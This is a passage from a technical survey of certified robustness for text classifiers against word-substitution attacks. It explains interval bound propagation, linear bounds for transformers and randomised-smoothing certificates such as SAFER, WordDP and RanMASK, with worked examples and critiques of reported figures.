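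### Is continuous robustness the wrong property for language?

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska call continuous robustness ill-posed for language because a single harmful vector that matches no word can stop a proof from covering valid synonyms, as the pocket did in the four-word example. This objection applies only to failed checks, because too large a region can prevent a proof but can't make one false.

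We learn very little from a failed check. The network may mislabel a real text, it may mislabel only a vector that corresponds to no text, or it may label every point in the ball correctly while the verification program is too imprecise to prove it.

Verification often fails because the program is crude. Casadio and colleagues ran several verification programs on the same boxes for one trained medical classifier. CORA verified 29% of the boxes, ERAN 57%, Marabou 82% and α,β-CROWN 88%. Someone who used only CORA might conclude that the classifier was fragile around most sentences.

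In *Language Models That Walk the Talk*, Chen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) place an L∞ ball around each word vector in a sentence and search for the largest radius, ε_max, at which they can still prove that a small transformer's prediction stays the same. They then compare ε_max with δ, the largest distance from any word in the sentence to one of its permitted replacements. If δ is at most ε_max, the balls contain every permitted replacement, so no combination of replacements can change the prediction.

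To keep δ small, Chen and colleagues first trained an embedding that pulls interchangeable words together. One task was to predict from a description of a person whether they earned more than $50,000 a year, and the prediction was not supposed to depend on words for gender. The embedding placed those words within 0.0003 of each other. A model with 8 transformer blocks passed the test on 90% of 50 sentences, but one with 10 blocks passed on only 12%, although both were 88% accurate. Chen and colleagues say that the larger model may be unfair or may just be harder to verify, and they count both cases as failures. That rule is sensible for issuing certificates, but it means the 12% shouldn't be read as a measure of bias. Any single pair of words is easy to check directly, for example by swapping "male" for "female" in the 44 sentences that failed and running the model again.

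Like a substitution set, a region in embedding space can contain texts with different correct labels, so a successful proof can guarantee an error. For example, if a region for robot questions also contains "You a chump", a proof that the classifier labels everything in the region as a robot question means that it gets that sentence wrong.

### Vectors that depend on the whole sentence

A ball in embedding space is easiest to interpret when each word has one fixed vector. BERT also starts from a fixed vector for each token, so a ball around these input vectors has a clear meaning. In later layers, the vector at each position depends on the rest of the sentence, so "bank" gets different vectors beside "river" and beside "loan". A ball around such a vector no longer corresponds to a list of replacements for the word. Replacing one word also moves the vectors at all the other positions, by amounts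 that depend on the sentence.

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, nevertheless work at the far end of the network, on the grounds that ε-balls carry no meaning for text. They trained three classifiers of toxic text, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and took the last internal vector for each of 10,000 harmful texts. They then drew boxes around these vectors. The final step of each classifier is only a weighted sum *w*·*x* + *b*, squeezed into a probability, so the lowest score in a box has an exact formula:

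*z*_min = Σ min(*w*ᵢ*l*ᵢ, *w*ᵢ*u*ᵢ) + *b*,

where *l*ᵢ and *u*ᵢ are the ends of the box in dimension *i*. In every configuration they tried, this worst point fell on the harmless side. Kezins and colleagues call these points safety holes, but acknowledge that nobody can turn one back into a text.

A two-dimensional example shows why such a hole may be empty. Suppose that two harmful texts have the vectors (1, 4) and (4, 1), and that the classifier flags a text if its two numbers add up to more than 3. Both texts add up to 5, so the classifier flags both. But the smallest upright box around them also contains (1, 1), which adds up to only 2, so the box fails. Kezins and colleagues rotate their boxes to fit the data, which removes some empty corners but not all of them. A box also fails if a harmful text inside it is misclassified, and the failure alone doesn't show which of the two happened.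 The boxes can leave out many harmful texts too. For the Llama classifier, a single box drawn around 9,900 harmful texts contained only 23% of the harmful texts held back for testing.

For sentence vectors, there is a direct way to check whether a ball can do its job. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) starts from two finite lists of edits to a sentence, one that preserves its meaning and one that changes it, for instance by negation or by swapping a name. It then compares the farthest edit on the first list with the nearest on the second:

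Δ² = (distance to the nearest meaning-changing edit)² − (distance to the farthest meaning-preserving edit)².

If Δ² is positive, some ball contains all the listed rewordings and none of the listed changes of meaning. Suppose instead that the farthest rewording lies at 0.5 and the sentence with "not" added lies at 0.3. Then Δ² = 0.09 − 0.25 = −0.16, and any ball that contains all the rewordings also contains the negated sentence. A positive Δ² applies only to the listed edits, and Chiang and Lee's tests of sentence similarity suggest that a positive value is far from guaranteed.

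## How can bounds in embedding space prove robustness to real word swaps?

One can prove robustness to real word swaps by enclosing the vectors of all the permitted words in a continuous region and showing that the classifier gives the correct label everywhere in that region. The region is built from the permitted words because a ball whose radius is chosen in advance may leave some of them out or include words with a different meaning.

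1. The region contains the vectors of every text in the perturbation set.
2. A program calculates a lower bound on the correct label's lead over the other labels, and this bound holds at every point of the region.
3. If the bound is above zero, the classifier labels every point of the region correctly, and therefore every permitted text.

Neither the region nor the bound has to be exact, because imprecision can prevent a proof but can't make a false one succeed.

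### Boxes and convex hulls

Suppose again that "good" at (0, 0) may stay or become "nice" at (0.3, 0) or "great" at (0, 0.4). Jia and colleagues enclose the permitted words in the smallest upright box. For each of the *d* numbers in a word vector, the box extends from the smallest to the largest value among the permitted words:

ℓⱼ = min φ(*w*)ⱼ and *u*ⱼ = max φ(*w*)ⱼ, over all *w* in *S*(*x*, *i*),

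where φ(*w*) is the vector of the word *w*. Here the box runs from 0 to 0.3 in one direction and from 0 to 0.4 in the other.

The convex hull is the smallest convex region containing the words, the shape a rubber band would take if stretched around them. For these three words it is a triangle. The earlier model classified points as "negative" in a pocket of radius 0.05 around (0.25, 0.25), where no word lies. Only some of the regions contain this pocket.

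| Region containing all three words | Area | Contains the pocket? |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ ball around "good", ε = 0.4 | 0.64 | yes |
| L2 ball around "good", ε = 0.4 | 0.50 | most of it |
| Box | 0.12 | yes |
| Convex hull | 0.06 | no |

The long edge of the triangle misses the pocket by 0.06, so a proof over the hull can succeed for this model. A proof over the box must fail. The difference between the hull and the box grows with the number of dimensions. The hull of nine words has at most eight dimensions, so it has no volume in a 300-dimensional space, whereas the box around them usually does.

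The box has the advantage of staying simple for a whole text, because the boxes for the individual words together form one large box. For a 100-word review with 300 numbers per word, 60,000 numbers describe this box completely. The hull of the permitted texts can have as many corners as there are texts, which for a typical IMDB review is 10³¹. A program can still handle the hull as long as it treats each word separately, but the hull becomes much harder to handle once the network combines words nonlinearly.

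### Carrying intervals through a network

Interval bound propagation (IBP) starts from the box and computes a lower and an upper bound for every number in the network. Each operation takes intervals and returns one that contains every result it could produce. Researchers first used IBP on image classifiers, and Jia and colleagues added the rules for products and softmax that language models need.

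An affine layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and adds a constant. To find its highest output, IBP takes the upper end of every input with a positive weight and the lower end of every input with a negative weight. The lowest output comes from the opposite choices. Suppose that a simple classifier without a pocket gives a word at (*a*, *b*) the score 0.9 − 2*a* − *b* and answers "positive" if the score is above zero. Over the box, the score can fall to

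0.9 − 2 × 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1,

so the proof fails. Yet "good" scores 0.9, "great" scores 0.5 and "nice" scores 0.3, all safely positive. The score of −0.1 belongs to the corner (0.3, 0.4), which combines the first number of "nice" with the second number of "great" and is not a word. Over the convex hull, the lowest score is 0.3, because a linear function always reaches its extremes at corners, and the corners of the hull are real words.

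ReLU, a common activation function, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Its output never falls when its input rises, so IBP only has to apply it to the two ends of the interval. The interval from −0.1 to 0.9 becomes 0 to 0.9. The same rule works for sigmoid and tanh, which are also common activation functions.

The product of two numbers that each vary within an interval is smallest and largest at the intervals' endpoints, so IBP computes the four products of endpoints and keeps the smallest and the largest. If one number lies between −1 and 2 and the other between 3 and 4, the four products are −3, −4, 6 and 8, so the result lies between −4 and 8. LSTMs use such products to control how much information passes from one step to the next. Attention layers compare the words of a text with each other using dot products, which are sums of many such products.

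The weight that softmax gives to entry *c* is largest when its own number is as high as possible and all the others are as low as possible, so its upper bound is

exp(*u*_c) / (exp(*u*_c) + Σ exp(ℓⱼ)), with the sum over all the other entries *j*.

The lower bound swaps the roles of *u* and ℓ. With two entries, each between 0 and 1, both weights lie between 0.27 and 0.73.

The two weights always add up to 1, but these intervals allow both to be 0.73 at once because IBP does not record how one number depends on another. If a number *x* between 0 and 1 reaches a later layer by two routes and that layer subtracts one copy from the other, the result is always 0, but IBP returns an interval from −1 to 1. This imprecision accumulates with every operation. Jia and colleagues suspect that this is why their LSTM, which has a long chain of steps, was harder to certify than their other networks.

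### A tighter region when only a few words may change

A box lets every word change at once, so Huang and colleagues built a different region for attackers with a substitution budget of *R* words. Let *x* be the original text as a list of vectors, and let *p*₁, …, *p*_M be the *M* texts that differ from it by one permitted substitution. Each of these changes is stretched by the budget:

*z*₀ = *x* and *z*ₘ = *x* + *R* × (*p*ₘ − *x*).

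The region is the convex hull of these *M* + 1 corners, which they call a simplex.

To see that it contains every permitted text, take a text *x*′ with *k* changed words, where *k* is at most *R*. The changes affect different positions, so they simply add up, and *x*′ equals *x* plus the *k* differences *p*ₘ − *x*. Each difference is 1/*R* of a stretched one, which gives

*x*′ = (1 − *k*/*R*) × *x* + (1/*R*) × (the sum of the *k* corners *z*ₘ).

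The weights are never negative, and they add up to (1 − *k*/*R*) + *k*/*R* = 1. So *x*′ is a weighted average of the corners and lies in their convex hull.

The number of corners does not depend on the budget. A sentence of twenty words with four replacements for each has 80 single changes, so it has 81 corners, even though a budget of three allows 76,081 texts. The program passes each corner through the first layer of the network and records the lowest and highest value of every output. These bounds are exact for the simplex, again because an affine function has its extremes at corners. From the next layer on, the program uses ordinary IBP.

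Suppose a linear classifier gives a text a score of 1, and the text has ten replaceable words. One replacement would lower the score by 0.3, and each of the other nine would lower it by 0.1. If an attacker may replace three words, the worst permitted text scores 1 − 0.3 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.5. The lowest-scoring corner of the simplex triples the largest change and scores 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, which is still positive and so proves robustness. A box has to allow all ten changes at once, which lowers the score to −0.2, so it cannot prove robustness here.

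Stretching can also make a correct classifier fail. In the four-word example, stretching the step from "good" to "nice" by a budget of three takes it to (0.9, 0), where "bad" lies. The simplex then includes a text in which "bad" replaces "good", so a classifier that correctly changes its prediction there can't pass. The box never extends past 0.3 in that direction, so neither region is always better.

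Huang and colleagues suspected that simplexes of this kind were too large when synonyms lay far apart in the embedding. Counter-fitted vectors, which bring synonyms closer together, raised the number of sentences that IBP could verify by up to 33.2%. The largest gain was for a normally trained network and a budget of one. All the networks in the study were shallow, and the researchers expected the bounds to loosen with more layers.

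### Training a network so that the proof succeeds

Applied to an ordinary network, IBP proves almost nothing. Jia and colleagues therefore trained networks to have good bounds. For each training review, they minimised

(1 − κ) × (ordinary error) + κ × (IBP's upper bound on the worst-case error),

with κ set to 0.8 for IMDB. The bound comes from a chain of simple operations, so gradient descent can reduce it like any other training error. At the start of training they shrank each box to the original word, and then let it grow to full size. With full-size boxes from the start, the certified accuracy of the convolutional network (CNN) fell by about 5 points, and that of the other two networks by about 20.

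The word vectors needed training too. Suppose two synonyms lie at (0, 0) and (1, 1). The box around them is a square, but their convex hull is only its diagonal. Rotating the vectors by 45 degrees can move the synonyms to (0, 0) and (1.41, 0), which shrinks the box to the line between them. Jia and colleagues added a layer that can learn such changes. It applies a linear map and a ReLU to each word's GloVe vector, and the program draws the box around the results.

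Drawing the box before scoring the words loosens the bounds. For the earlier score of 0.9 − 2*a* − *b*, it gives a range of −0.1 to 0.9, whereas scoring each word first and then taking an interval gives 0.3 to 0.9. With the box drawn after the extra layer, the researchers' CNN reached about 72% certified accuracy on the development set. No CNN they trained without the layer, or with the box drawn before it, exceeded 52.2%.

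The IMDB results come from 1,000 randomly chosen test reviews. Data augmentation here means training on each original review plus four random permitted versions of it.

| Network | Training | Accuracy under genetic attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | Normal | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| CNN | Data augmentation | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| CNN | IBP | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| Average of word vectors | Normal | 9.6% | 0.8% |
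| Average of word vectors | Data augmentation | 34.6% | 3.5% |
| Average of word vectors | IBP | 70.5% | 68.9% |
| LSTM | Normal | 6.9% | 0.0% |
| LSTM | Data augmentation | 33.0% | 0.0% |
| LSTM | IBP | 64.7% | 63.0% |

These figures are from the preprint. Its abstract gives 8% for normal training, 35% for data augmentation and 75% for IBP training. The abstract of the conference version by Jia and colleagues gives 12%, 41% and 75%.

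For the IBP-trained CNN, accuracy under attack and certified accuracy are less than a point apart, so robust accuracy, which lies between them, is known to within a point. For the CNN with data augmentation, robust accuracy could be anywhere between 0.3% and 35.2%. IBP is very loose for networks that were not trained with it, so the failed certificates don't show that this network is wrong on nearly every review.

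IBP training has a price, since the CNN's clean accuracy fell from 89% to 81%. Whether that is worth paying depends on how common attacks are. If nobody alters the reviews, the normal network makes fewer mistakes. If some reviews arrive with the worst permitted substitutions, the IBP-trained network comes out ahead once these make up roughly one review in ten. (At 11%, for instance, the normal network gets at most 80.1% of all reviews right and the IBP-trained one at least 80.3%.)

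When the attack fooled the IBP-trained CNN, the network's confidence in the correct label had usually been low before the attack. It had given that label more than 70% probability in only 14% of these cases, compared with 92% for the normally trained network. Attacks on the IBP-trained CNN either succeeded after changing a couple of words or failed.

A network can get certificates by relying on words that the attacker isn't allowed to replace. To prevent this, Jia and colleagues deleted every word outside the 50,000-word vocabulary of the counter-fitted vectors, because such words have no permitted replacements. But 24,389 words inside the vocabulary have none either, so training probably still rewards relying on them. The certificates are still valid for the given lists, though an attacker with longer lists might push accuracy below 74.2%.

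They also tested a task in which the network classifies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The attacker may change only the second sentence, which is short. With IBP training, a network that adds up the word vectors of each sentence reached 75.0% accuracy under attack and 72.7% certified accuracy. Data augmentation reached 68.5% under attack but only 7.7% certified. Its accuracy under attack was much closer to that of IBP training than on IMDB, presumably because a few random samples cover a short sentence much better than a long review.

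IBP is fast once the network is trained. Certifying 1,000 reviews with the CNN took 5 seconds, while the genetic attack on the same reviews took over 3 hours. With IBP training, each pass through the data took two to four times as long as in normal training.

### Transformers

Attention makes transformers harder to bound. For every pair of positions in a text, an attention layer takes the dot product of a "query" vector from one and a "key" vector from the other. Softmax turns these dot products into weights for averaging a third set of vectors, the "values". If one word changes, both vectors in many of the dot products can change, and so can the output at every position.

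Shi and colleagues replace IBP's constant bounds with linear ones, which keep track of how each number depends on the input. For a product *xy*, with *x* between ℓₓ and *u*ₓ and *y* between ℓᵧ and *u*ᵧ, the lower bound follows from the fact that (*x* − ℓₓ)(*y* − ℓᵧ) can't be negative. Multiplying this out gives

*xy* ≥ ℓᵧ*x* + ℓₓ*y* − ℓₓℓᵧ.

The right-hand side is a plane that never rises above the product. The inequality (*x* − ℓₓ)(*u*ᵧ − *y*) ≥ 0 similarly gives a plane that never falls below it. The program combines these planes through all the layers to get linear bounds on the final score in terms of the original word vectors.

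The tests used transformers with one to three layers and ten correctly classified sentences of up to 32 words from each dataset. The table gives the average L2 radius within which one word's vector can move without changing the prediction. The last column gives the average distance to the nearest vocabulary word that does change it.

| Texts | Layers | Radius proved by IBP | Radius proved by linear bounds | Nearest word that changes the label |
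|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 1 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| Yelp | 2 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| Yelp | 3 | 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.072 | 1.090 |
| SST | 1 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.454 | 0.658 |
| SST | 2 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.315 | 0.628 |
| SST | 3 | 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.173 | 0.590 |

Each extra layer shrinks the radius that IBP can prove by a factor of several hundred or more. The linear bounds lose much less, but their proved radius on Yelp still falls from 48% of the distance in the last column to 7% as layers are added. That distance hardly changes with depth, so the bounds are probably getting looser rather than the models getting more fragile. When two words may change, the average radius for the three-layer model is 0.035 on Yelp and 0.083 on SST.

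IBP gave poor results on these transformers, which were not trained with it, but it can work with attention. Jia and colleagues trained a simpler attention model with IBP on the sentence-pair task and certified 72.4% of the test set. Shi and colleagues did not attempt BERT, which they considered too hard to verify tightly with the methods available in 2020.

*Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) presents DeepT, a verifier used to certify real word swaps as well as radii. DeepT describes regions as zonotopes, in which each number is a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns between −1 and 1. If *x* = 0.5 + 0.5*e*, then *x* − *x* is 0 for every *e*, whereas IBP would return −1 to 1. DeepT also uses the fact that softmax weights add up to 1, as *Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022) explains.

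DeepT was the first method to certify transformers on long sequences in which every word may be replaced by any of its synonyms. It certified a high share of these sequences, and checking all the combinations one at a time would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long. The certificates guarantee robustness to real word swaps, but the sets of combinations must have been far smaller than the 10³¹ versions of a typical IMDB review, because no computer could check that many in 1,000 times DeepT's running time.

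The paper also reports average certified radii 28 times larger than the previous best. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, say instead that DeepT is faster than Shi and colleagues' method but doesn't verify more. The two claims may refer to different versions of that method, since Shi and colleagues offer a slow one that works backwards through every layer and a faster one that treats attention layers separately.

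Two papers from 2026 improve the bound on products. Shi and colleagues use one plane as a lower bound, but another valid one, *u*ᵧ*x* + *u*ₓ*y* − *u*ₓ*u*ᵧ, follows from (*u*ₓ − *x*)(*u*ᵧ − *y*) ≥ 0. If both numbers lie between 0 and 1, the original plane is 0 everywhere and the alternative is *x* + *y* − 1. At (0.9, 0.9), the alternative gives 0.8, close to the true product of 0.81. At (0.1, 0.1), where the product is 0.01, it gives −0.8, so the original is much better.

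Any weighted average of the two planes is also a valid bound:

(1 − α) × (original plane) + α × (alternative plane), with α between 0 and 1.

Huang, Wei and colleagues point out that all these averages have the same mean distance from the product, so mean distance can't be used to choose between them. The proof depends on how tight the bound is at the input where the classifier comes closest to an error, so they adjust α separately for each proof. They also construct a second family of planes from curved bounds that fit the product more closely. The two families together verified 85% of the cases that existing methods could not.

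*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) derives the same averages differently. The best bound at each point is the higher of the two planes, which equals the original plane plus ReLU(alternative − original). That bound has a kink, so it isn't linear, but verifiers already have good ways to bound a ReLU from below with a line, whose slope here is α. One version of the program, r-BuFFeT, sets each α to 0 or 1 by a simple rule, while the other, o-BuFFeT, adjusts every α by gradient descent until the proof succeeds or time runs out.

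They compared r-BuFFeT and o-BuFFeT with Shi and colleagues' method on transformers of one to six layers and on TinyBERT, a compressed BERT with four layers. They let only one word change and measured the change by the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. In the best cases with six layers, r-BuFFeT certified a radius 1.8 times that of Shi and colleagues' method, and o-BuFFeT certified one 3.6 times as large. The best improvement on TinyBERT was about 2.7 times, and one-layer transformers showed hardly any improvement.

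The extra precision takes time. On SST, the average time per task for the six-layer model was 11 seconds with the earlier method, 13 with r-BuFFeT and 974 with o-BuFFeT. For TinyBERT, the averages were 4, 5 and 281 seconds.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a ball in the embedding space may contain few meaningful words, and suggest combining their verifier with regions built around real sentences. Their larger radii therefore show progress on the bounding step but do not yet certify robustness to synonym attacks. The method in *Are Transformers More Robust?* computes the smallest harmful change exactly, but Liu and colleagues note that it scales less well, and according to Huang, Wei and colleagues, no exact method can yet handle a model the size of BERT.

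### Bounding how fast the score can change

Instead of enclosing the words in a region, one can limit how fast the network's output changes and multiply by how far the words move. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, do this with a growth bound matrix. Let *F*ᵢ be the *i*-th output of a network or of one of its parts. The entry *M*ᵢⱼ of the matrix is a number that the slope of *F*ᵢ with respect to input *j* never exceeds in size, anywhere in the permitted domain. For any change δ to the input,

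|*F*ᵢ(*x* + δ) − *F*ᵢ(*x*)| ≤ Σⱼ *M*ᵢⱼ |δⱼ|.

On the straight line from *x* to *x* + δ, each input coordinate *j* contributes at most *M*ᵢⱼ|δⱼ| to the change in the output, provided the line stays inside the domain where the bounds hold.

This gives a test for word swaps. At each position, the test takes the largest value of Σⱼ *M*ⱼ|δⱼ| over all permitted replacements. It then adds up these values over the text, or only the *R* largest if the attacker can swap at most *R* words. If the total is smaller than the classifier's score for the correct answer, no permitted text can change the label. In the earlier example, the slopes of 0.9 − 2*a* − *b* have sizes 2 and 1. Moving to "nice" can lower the score by 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 and moving to "great" by 0.4, so the lowest possible score is exactly 0.3, a result the box did not give.

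The test is exact here because the score is linear and both replacements lower it. In general, it loses information because it ignores direction. A replacement at (−0.3, 0) would raise the score by 0.6, but the test treats it as if it might lower the score by 0.6. The test also loses information by using the steepest slope found anywhere in the domain, even if the network's output barely changes near the text being tested.

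Bouri and Saoud use the matrix mainly in training, where they minimise

(1 − β) × (ordinary error) + β × (the sum of all entries of *M*).

The penalty makes the network less sensitive to its input, but a certificate also requires the classifier's score to exceed the total change that word swaps could cause. Bouri and Saoud object that most certified defences unrealistically assume the defender knows the attacker's synonym lists. Their penalty needs no lists, but a certificate for a particular text does, because the bound depends on how far each word may move in embedding space.

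They derive formulas for a CNN, an LSTM and S4, a model that reads a text step by step with a linear update. For S4 the slopes are constant, so the matrix comes directly from the weights. For an LSTM, the formula covers a single step, which takes in one word and the network's memory from the step before. A guarantee for a whole review has to account for how changes carry through every step. If each step can enlarge a change by a factor of 1.1, a hundred steps can enlarge it by a factor of almost 14,000.

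Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, add bounds on the second derivatives, which measure how fast the slopes themselves change. If *T*ᵢⱼₖ bounds the size of the second derivative of *F*ᵢ with respect to inputs *j* and *k*, their inequality is

|*F*ᵢ(*x* + δ) − *F*ᵢ(*x*)| ≤ Σⱼ *M*ᵢⱼ |δⱼ| + ½ Σⱼₖ *T*ᵢⱼₖ |δⱼ| |δₖ|.

The new bound is correct, but it never gives a better certificate than the 2025 inequality. The first sum already limits the change, because *M* bounds the slope over the whole domain, and the second sum can only make the limit larger. Take *F*(*x*) = *x*² for *x* between −1 and 1, so that *M* = 2 and *T* = 2. A move from 0 to 0.3 changes the output by 0.09. The first-order bound is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, and the new bound is 0.6 + 0.09 = 0.69.

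Second derivatives would help if the first sum used the actual slope at *x* instead of the largest slope anywhere. In the example, the slope at 0 is 0, so the bound would be 0 + 0.09, which is exact. The inequality as stated therefore doesn't support the paper's claim of tighter certificates, although penalising *T* in training may still produce a smoother and more robust network. Bouri and colleagues report "certified robust accuracy" of 90.7% on one dataset, but this figure is certified accuracy in the strict sense only if the score exceeds the bound for every text counted.

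The second-order method covers only CNNs and LSTMs, and its tensor *T* grows quickly. For an LSTM step with 300 numbers per word and 300 in each part of its memory, *M* has 270,000 entries and *T* has 243 million.

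## Can robustness be certified by randomising the words themselves?

Randomised smoothing proves robustness without analysing the network's internals. It turns an existing classifier, the base classifier, into one that decides by vote. A program makes many randomly altered copies of each text, the base classifier labels every copy, and the new classifier returns the most common label. If an attacker changes only a few words, most random copies of the changed text could also have come from the original. The vote can then shift only a little, so the winning label stays the same if its lead was large enough.

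The guarantee applies only to the voting classifier, so the base classifier may still be fragile. It also concerns the exact vote shares over all possible copies, which nobody can compute for a long text. The program estimates them from a few thousand copies, so the certificate holds with a stated statistical confidence, such as 99%. In use, the classifier also votes on a finite sample, so it may occasionally return a label other than the certified one if an attack leaves the vote nearly tied.

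### Votes over synonyms

SAFER, the method of Ye and colleagues, gives each word *x* a pool *P*(*x*) in addition to its substitution set *S*(*x*). The pool is usually the larger of the two. To make a randomised copy of a text, the defender replaces each word with one drawn uniformly at random from its pool.

1. Suppose the attacker replaces *x* with *x*′, and that the two words have pools of the same size. A random draw from *P*(*x*) also belongs to *P*(*x*′) with probability |*P*(*x*) ∩ *P*(*x*′)| / |*P*(*x*)|. Let *q*(*x*) be the smallest value of this overlap over all *x*′ in *S*(*x*).
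2. The program draws each word independently, so overlaps multiply. If the attacker may change *R* words, the worst choice is the *R* words with the smallest overlaps. At least a fraction ∏ *q*(*x*) of the original's copies, with the product over those *R* words, could also have come from the attacked text.
3. The base classifier gives a shared copy the same label whichever text it came from, and both texts produce it with the same probability. Only the remaining fraction, *q*_X = 1 − ∏ *q*(*x*), can vote differently.
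4. The correct label therefore loses at most *q*_X of the vote, and any other label gains at most *q*_X.
5. If the correct label leads the runner-up by more than 2*q*_X, no permitted text can overturn the result.

If the attacker may change three words and each overlap is 90%, then *q*_X = 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, and the correct label must lead by more than 54.2 points. A vote of 78% to 22% is enough. With ten changed words, *q*_X is 0.65 and the required lead is 130 points, which is impossible. Ye and colleagues prove that this bound is the best possible given only the base classifier's vote shares.

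The way they build the pools nevertheless lets them certify long reviews in which every word may change. They link words through chains of synonyms. If a chain connects at most 100 words, all of them share one pool, so their overlap is 100% and swapping them uses up none of the lead. Only swaps of words in larger groups, whose pools contain the 100 nearest members, use up any of it. The limit of 100 is a compromise, because larger pools make the copies of different texts more alike but also garble the copies. On IMDB with a convolutional network, a limit of 20 gave 88.5% clean accuracy but only 65.6% certified accuracy, 100 gave 88.1% and 81.2%, and 1,000 gave 67.5% and 65.1%.

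The program estimates the vote from 5,000 copies and allows for sampling error. With two labels and 99% confidence, the observed lead must exceed 2*q*_X by 4.6 percentage points. If a text's true lead does not exceed 2*q*_X, the chance of certifying it anyway is at most 1%.

With the same convolutional network, SAFER certified 81.16% of IMDB reviews, and IBP, as Jia and colleagues used it, certified 79.74%. The test set of 1,250 reviews is barely large enough to resolve that gap. The gap was wider on Amazon reviews with five possible labels, 24.92% to 14.00%. SAFER's larger advantage is that it needs only the base classifier's answers, so it also works with BERT, with which it certified 87.35% of IMDB reviews. TextFooler had reduced an ordinary BERT's accuracy from 91% to 20.1%. All these figures depend on the synonym lists. With their own lists, Jia and colleagues certified 74.2% using IBP,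 rather than 79.74%.

### A certificate borrowed from privacy

WordDP, presented by Wang, Tang and colleagues (2021) in *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Attack with Differential Privacy*, bounds the change in the vote by a factor instead of a difference. Differential privacy adds randomness to a database query so that changing one record hardly affects the answer. WordDP treats the text as the database and each word as a record. If no permitted change can multiply or divide any label's average score by more than *e*^ε, the top label is safe when its score exceeds *e*^(2ε) times the runner-up's. Here ε is a privacy parameter, not the radius of a ball. At ε = 0.5 the required ratio is 2.7, so a label that scores 75% against the runner-up's 25% passes. At ε = 1.5 the required ratio is 20, and Wang and colleagues could certify almost nothing.

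WordDP took 6.25 seconds per IMDB review, compared with 230 for SAFER. But WordDP's proof has a gap when the attacker has a substitution budget, because it assumes that the copies of the original text and the copies of the attacked text are drawn from the same set. Suppose a text has ten words with one synonym each, the budget is one substitution, and the classifier errs only when two or more words have changed. The original has eleven possible copies (itself and ten with one change), all correctly labelled, so WordDP certifies it. After the attacker changes one word, nine of the eleven possible copies of the new text differ from the original by two words, so the vote gives the wrong label.

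Wang and colleagues also report 97.2% accuracy on IMDB reviews attacked with PWWS, counting only those whose original texts the method had certified. This figure is easy to mistake for certified accuracy, but it measures accuracy under only one attack.

### Hiding most of the words

RanMASK, from Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, does without synonym lists. It hides a random selection of words behind a blank marker and lets the base classifier vote on what is left. Suppose a text has *L* words, each copy leaves *k* of them visible, and the attacker has changed *d*. If all the changed words are hidden, the copy is identical to a copy of the original and gets the same label. There are C(*L*, *k*) ways to choose the visible words and C(*L* − *d*, *k*) ways that avoid every changed word, so at least one changed word is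 visible with probability

Δ = 1 − C(*L* − *d*, *k*) / C(*L*, *k*).

The correct label can lose at most Δ of the vote, so it keeps a majority if its share on the original text is above 0.5 + Δ. The numbers below are for a text of 40 words with four left visible.

| Words changed | Chance that a changed word is visible | Vote share needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| 3 | 27.7% | 77.7% |
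| 5 | 42.7% | 92.7% |
| 6 | 49.3% | 99.3% |
| 7 | 55.2% | impossible |

If half the words stay visible, one changed word appears in half the copies, so even a unanimous vote can't guarantee that the prediction would stay the same. Useful certificates therefore require hiding most of the text. Classifiers can still identify news topics fairly well under this condition. On AG News, a RoBERTa model (a variant of BERT) was 96.2% accurate with 40% of the words hidden and 91.1% accurate with 90% hidden. On the short film reviews of SST, accuracy with 90% hidden was 49.6%, no better than guessing, because the one word that carries the opinion is nearly always hidden.

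The attacker may replace the *d* words with anything, including typos and words that no defender would have listed. This is the method's main advantage over SAFER. However, as with any guarantee that doesn't use substitution lists, the certified set includes texts with "good" changed to "bad".

Zeng and colleagues use a less demanding test than the one above. They multiply Δ by β, which is the share of copies with a visible changed word that the classifier labelled correctly before the change, since only those correct labels can be lost. This is valid if the changed positions are known, but the attacker chooses them, and Zeng and colleagues estimate β by averaging over random positions. Suppose that the classifier labels 58% of a review's copies "positive", including every copy that shows "love", and that each word is visible in 10% of the copies. Using the average for β gives a loss of 5.8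 points, which leaves a majority of 52.2%. But an attacker who replaces "love" can remove 10 points, which leaves 48%. The guarantee covers every choice of words only if β is set to 1.

Their main results, from 5,000 copies at 95% confidence, are that at least half of the AG News texts withstand any five changed words and at least half of the SST texts withstand any two. Both figures are probably one too high. The same experiments list a median of one certified word on AG News with only 40% of the words hidden, but a changed word would then be visible in 60% of the copies, so neither version of the test could certify even one word. The published pseudocode explains the discrepancy, because it returns the first *d* that fails the test instead of the last that passes. In *CERT-ED*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) reran RanMASK on AG News with 90% of the words hidden and found a median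 of four.

Voting also makes attacks harder, independently of any certificate. On AG News, TextFooler reduced the accuracy of an undefended RoBERTa to 15.8%. With masking, accuracy under attack was 42.7% when the copies' scores were averaged and 55.1% when only their votes were counted. Zeng and colleagues attribute the difference to greedy search, which relies on small changes in the scores that a vote count often hides.

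### Insertions, deletions and reordering

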